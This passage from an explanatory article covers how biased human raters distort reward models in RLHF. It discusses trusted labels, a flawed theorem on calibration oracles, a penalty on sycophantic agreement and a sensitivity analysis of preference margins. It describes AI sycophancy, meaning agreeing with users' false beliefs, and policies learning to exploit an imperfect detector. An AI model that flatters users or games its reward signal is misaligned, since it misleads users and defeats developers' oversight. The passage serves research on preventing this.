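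A developer can also use trusted labels to find bad ones. Min and colleagues used influence functions with only 171 trusted comparisons to look for labels that favoured flattery. They also simulated an expert showing a less skilled rater which choices were harming the reward model, so that the rater could change strategy.

### Is it enough to know where raters are biased?

A theorem in *Murphy's Laws of AI Alignment* (Gaikwad, 2025) would make trusted answers unnecessary. It assumes that raters are biased on a certain share of prompts and that a "calibration oracle" identifies those prompts for the developer. The developer could then supposedly learn the right answers by asking for comparisons on those prompts and taking a majority vote.

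The theorem considers two possible worlds. In the first, response A is better on the affected prompts, and raters choose the better response slightly more than half of the time, say 60%. In the second, B is better, and raters choose the better response only 40% of the time. Raters therefore choose A 60% of the time in both worlds, so no number of comparisons can distinguish the two. In the proof, the developer counts how often raters choose the better response, but this requires already knowing which response is better.

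The theorem therefore fails under its own definitions. To correct the bias, a developer must know its direction as well as where it occurs. Knowing only where it occurs still helps the developer decide where to buy trusted labels. If raters are biased on 5% of prompts, a random sample of 1,000 trusted labels will include only about 50 from those prompts, but a developer who can identify them can collect all 1,000 there.

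### A penalty on an unwanted feature

Some biases concern a feature that a program can detect. A developer can then leave the raters' labels alone and subtract a penalty from the reward. Shapira and colleagues work out the right size of penalty for sycophancy. Let A(x,y) be 1 if a response agrees with the user's belief and 0 if it does not. On prompts where the user's belief is false, the corrected reward is:

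r(x,y) − λA(x,y)

The aim is to stop training from making the policy more sycophantic than it was before, while changing the rest of its behaviour as little as possible. The researchers prove that exactly one policy does this, and that it corresponds to the penalty:

λ = max{0, (1/β) ln(m₁/m₀)}

As before, β is the strength of training, and m₁ and m₀ are the averages of exp(βr) over the base policy's agreeing and correcting responses, respectively. In the earlier example with a few excellent corrections, the penalty at β = 1 is 0.83, so agreement stays at its original 50% instead of rising to 70%. At β = 3, the penalty is zero because training already reduces agreement without it.

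Calculating a separate penalty for every prompt would take a lot of computation, so Shapira and colleagues also derive a single penalty that prevents agreement from increasing on average. Agreement could still rise on some prompts if it fell on others. Neither version removes the sycophancy already in the base policy.

To use the agreement penalty that Shapira and colleagues propose, a developer must know which of the users' beliefs are false, which requires an independent standard, and must detect agreement reliably. Shapira and colleagues warn that agreement is often implied, for example by selective framing, and that a policy trained against an imperfect detector may learn to exploit the detector's mistakes. They did not test the penalty in training, but they cite work by Papadatos and Freedman in which subtracting a measure of agreement from the reward reduced sycophancy under best-of-N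 sampling.

The rule suits sycophancy because agreeing with a false belief is never the right answer. It suits bullet points less well. If they make some responses easier to read, their use should increase, and a penalty that held it at the original rate would remove that improvement along with the bias.

### How much bias would overturn a preference?

A developer with none of this knowledge can still calculate how large a bias would change a conclusion, as the COMPAS analysis did for undetected crime. For comparisons, the natural unit for this bias is the reward gap. The 58% preference for bullet points, for example, corresponds to a gap of 0.32, so a bias of 0.32 in favour of bullet points would account for the whole preference. If the bias were larger, the other response would be better.

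The table gives the bias that would cancel other preferences. The last column assumes that raters are really evenly divided between two responses, and gives the share of those preferring one response who would have to choose the other anyway to produce that bias.

| Recorded preference | Bias that would cancel it | Share who would have to switch |
|---|---|---|
| 55% | 0.20 | 10% |
| 58% | 0.32 | 16% |
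| 65.5% | 0.64 | 31% |
| 80% | 1.39 | 60% |
| 90% | 2.20 | 80% |

A 58% preference is fragile because formatting might well sway one in six of the raters who would otherwise prefer the other response. An 80% preference is much safer, at least against this kind of bias.

If the developer can defend a limit on the bias, the analysis gives a range for the true gap. With a bias of at most 0.20 in either direction, the true gap behind a 58% preference lies between 0.12 and 0.52, so between 53% and 63% of unbiased raters would prefer bullet points. Bullet points rank higher throughout this range, but the effect on a trained policy remains very uncertain. At β = 10, a gap of 0.12 would multiply the odds of bullet points by about 3, and a gap of 0.52 by about 180.

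The limit has to come from outside the comparisons. One source is the bias statistic of Shapira and colleagues, the average log-odds that raters choose agreement over correction. On questions where the user is known to be wrong, any positive value is a bias, because the correction is the better response. A developer could measure the statistic on those questions and assume that the bias is no larger on questions nobody can check, though raters may well be more easily swayed when they have no facts to judge by.

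Comparisons alone cannot supply the limit because the learned gap is a sum:

reward gap = difference in quality + directional bias

The Bradley-Terry formula predicts choices from the sum of the quality difference and the bias, not from either one separately. A sum of 0.32 could come from a quality difference of 0.32 and no bias, no quality difference and a bias of 0.32, or a quality difference of −0.68 and a bias of 1. In all three cases, the formula predicts that 58% of raters will choose the response with bullet points, however many times the comparison is repeated.

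Arrest records are ambiguous too, but if police never arrest innocent people, the arrest rate is a lower limit on the true rate of offending. Raters' choices provide no such limit, because raters can err in either direction, and a preference of any size could in principle come entirely from bias.
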